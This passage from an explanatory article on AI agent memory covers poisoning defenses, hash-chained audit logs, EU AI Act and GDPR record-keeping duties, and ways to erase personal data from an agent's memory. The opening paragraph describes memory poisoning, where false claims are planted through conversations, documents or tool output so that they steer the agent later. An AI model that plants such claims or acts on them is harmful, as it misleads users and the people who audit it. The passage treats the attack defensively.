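Memory poisoning is the broader practice of planting harmful content in a memory so that it affects the agent later. The content can arrive through a conversation, a document or a tool's output, and rewording can make it hard to recognize by the time the agent uses it. According to the survey, average accuracy is a poor measure of a defense. A false address planted for one bakery affects only questions about that bakery, so blocking it might hardly change the average score over a thousand questions. A better test is to plant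 known false claims and count how many lead to an action.

When someone discovers a planted claim, forward tracing limits the damage. The wholesaler can set aside every claim from the same page or account and review the deliveries based on those claims.

### Logs that reveal alterations

An audit is only as trustworthy as its log, and the company that runs an agent can usually edit that log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short string, and even a small change to the text produces a different string. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

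*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*),

where ‖ means that the program joins the two. If somebody changes the entry of 10 March from "9 Pine Street" to "19 Pine Street", its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it, or delete the last few entries. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor. Anyone can then check the log against that hash.

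The chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received the hash, but not that the entries were true. If the driver visited the wrong shop, or the extraction model misread a date, the log will still contain the mistake. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Wang and colleagues make the same point about inferred links, which can be wrong even in a protected record. They reviewed agent-tracing systems and found none described as having protection against later changes.

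### What European law requires

Two EU laws affect these records, and they can conflict. The AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including a right to have it erased.

The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override both minimums. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or a source for each remembered claim.

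An agent that looks up bakeries' addresses would not normally be high-risk. It could become high-risk if the wholesaler used its records of who was right to evaluate the drivers, because the Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk uses.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk uses on that list, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company can find its deadline in the current consolidated text of the Act, which includes any amendments in force.

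The GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Several of its provisions matter for a memory.

- **Accuracy.** Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date for the purpose it serves. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. An old address with an end date can be accurate as history, but the same address listed as current is not.
- **Source.** Under Article 15, a person can ask what data a company holds about them. If the company got the data from somebody else, it has to provide any available information about the source.
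- **Erasure.** Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it or they withdraw the consent it relied on. There are exceptions, including data that the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

If the bakery's owner runs it under her own name, its address may be personal data about her. The wholesaler would then have to be able to tell her that it learned of the move from a driver on 10 March. The driver has rights too, so the wholesaler may have reason to withhold his name.

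### Erasing a claim from a history that keeps everything

Suppose the owner closes her account and asks the wholesaler to erase her data. Earlier sections recommended keeping superseded claims, original messages and the links between them, which now makes erasure harder. Marking her address "superseded" or closing its record time would leave the text in place. Qin and Lu acknowledge this limit of their design and say that erasure has to remove the stored claims, their embeddings and any values derived from them. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) adds cached records to the list. Saved prompts, handoffs between agents and backups can also contain copies.

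There are three main methods, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Method | What remains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a marker | An identifier, a date and a reason | Backups and copies elsewhere |
| Destroying the encryption key | Encrypted text that nobody can read | Copies outside the encrypted records |
| Rebuilding derived claims | Whatever the other sources support | Claims with no recorded link to the source |

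**Deletion with a marker** removes the content and leaves an entry such as "claim 208, erased on 2 June at the subject's request". An auditor can then see that the agent once used a claim that no longer exists, and a program that restores an old backup can use the marker to delete claim 208 again. The marker must not reveal the erased content, as "Erased: owner's allergy to sesame" would.

A marker can also fit into a hash chain. The chain contains *H*(*s* ‖ text) in place of the message, where *s* is a random number stored with the message. When the wholesaler deletes the text and *s*, the chain still passes its check. Without *s*, somebody could recover a deleted address by hashing every address in town and finding the one that matches.

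**Destroying the encryption key** helps erase records from backups, which are hard to edit one record at a time. The program encrypts each person's records with a separate key, then erases them everywhere by deleting every copy of that key. The method fails if a summary or search index holds the same information unencrypted. Embeddings are a particular risk because they can reveal much of the text they came from, and a search normally needs them in readable form. Encrypted data remains personal data as long as somebody has the key.

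**Rebuilding derived claims** is for notes that combine several people's information. A summary might read "Miller & Daughters and Miller's Hardware both take deliveries before eight." The program should delete that summary and write a new one from the hardware store's messages alone. Asking a model to edit the old summary is riskier, since a phrase such as "the other Miller" might survive. Often too little is left to rebuild from. In *MEMOREPAIR*'s tests on tool records, attempting every possible repair restored 24.6% of the repairable items after a deletion and 48.8% after a correction, which supplies a replacement.

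If a company has trained a model on its agent's memories, it has to adjust the model as well as erase the store. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on tool records, measuring how well it suppressed the deleted material. Repairing only the store raised the score from 8.7% to 12.5%. Repairing the store and adjusting the model raised it to 86.4%, so erasure was still incomplete.

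The three methods work best together. To handle the owner's request, the wholesaler could first stop the agent from using any affected claim, then delete her messages and claims, destroy her key, and rebuild the notes that other customers' records still support. It would keep the invoices that tax law requires, but store them outside the agent's memory. It would also pass the request on to other companies that had received her data, as the GDPR requires unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

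Erasure is easier if the logs contain references instead of copies. A prompt log can store the template and the identifiers of the claims inserted into it, so that deleting a claim also removes its text from every logged prompt. The auditor can still see that claim 208 was in the prompt on 12 March, but can no longer read the claim, and nobody can replay that decision exactly. The wholesaler has to accept this or show that one of the exceptions allows it to keep the text longer.

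The links limit how complete an erasure can be. *MemShift* (2026) notes that withdrawing consent for derived items requires knowing what they really depended on, and that a log of what the model read only approximates this. Deleting everything the model produced after reading the owner's message would remove many unrelated notes, while deleting only the claims that cite the message could leave some copies behind.

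A developer can test the process with an invented customer who has a distinctive name and address. The agent should summarize the customer's messages, pass them to another agent and plan a delivery from them. After an erasure request, the developer can search the store, indexes, logs and a restored backup for the name and address, and ask the agent where to send the customer's goods. Any remaining trace of these details points to a copy that the links missed.
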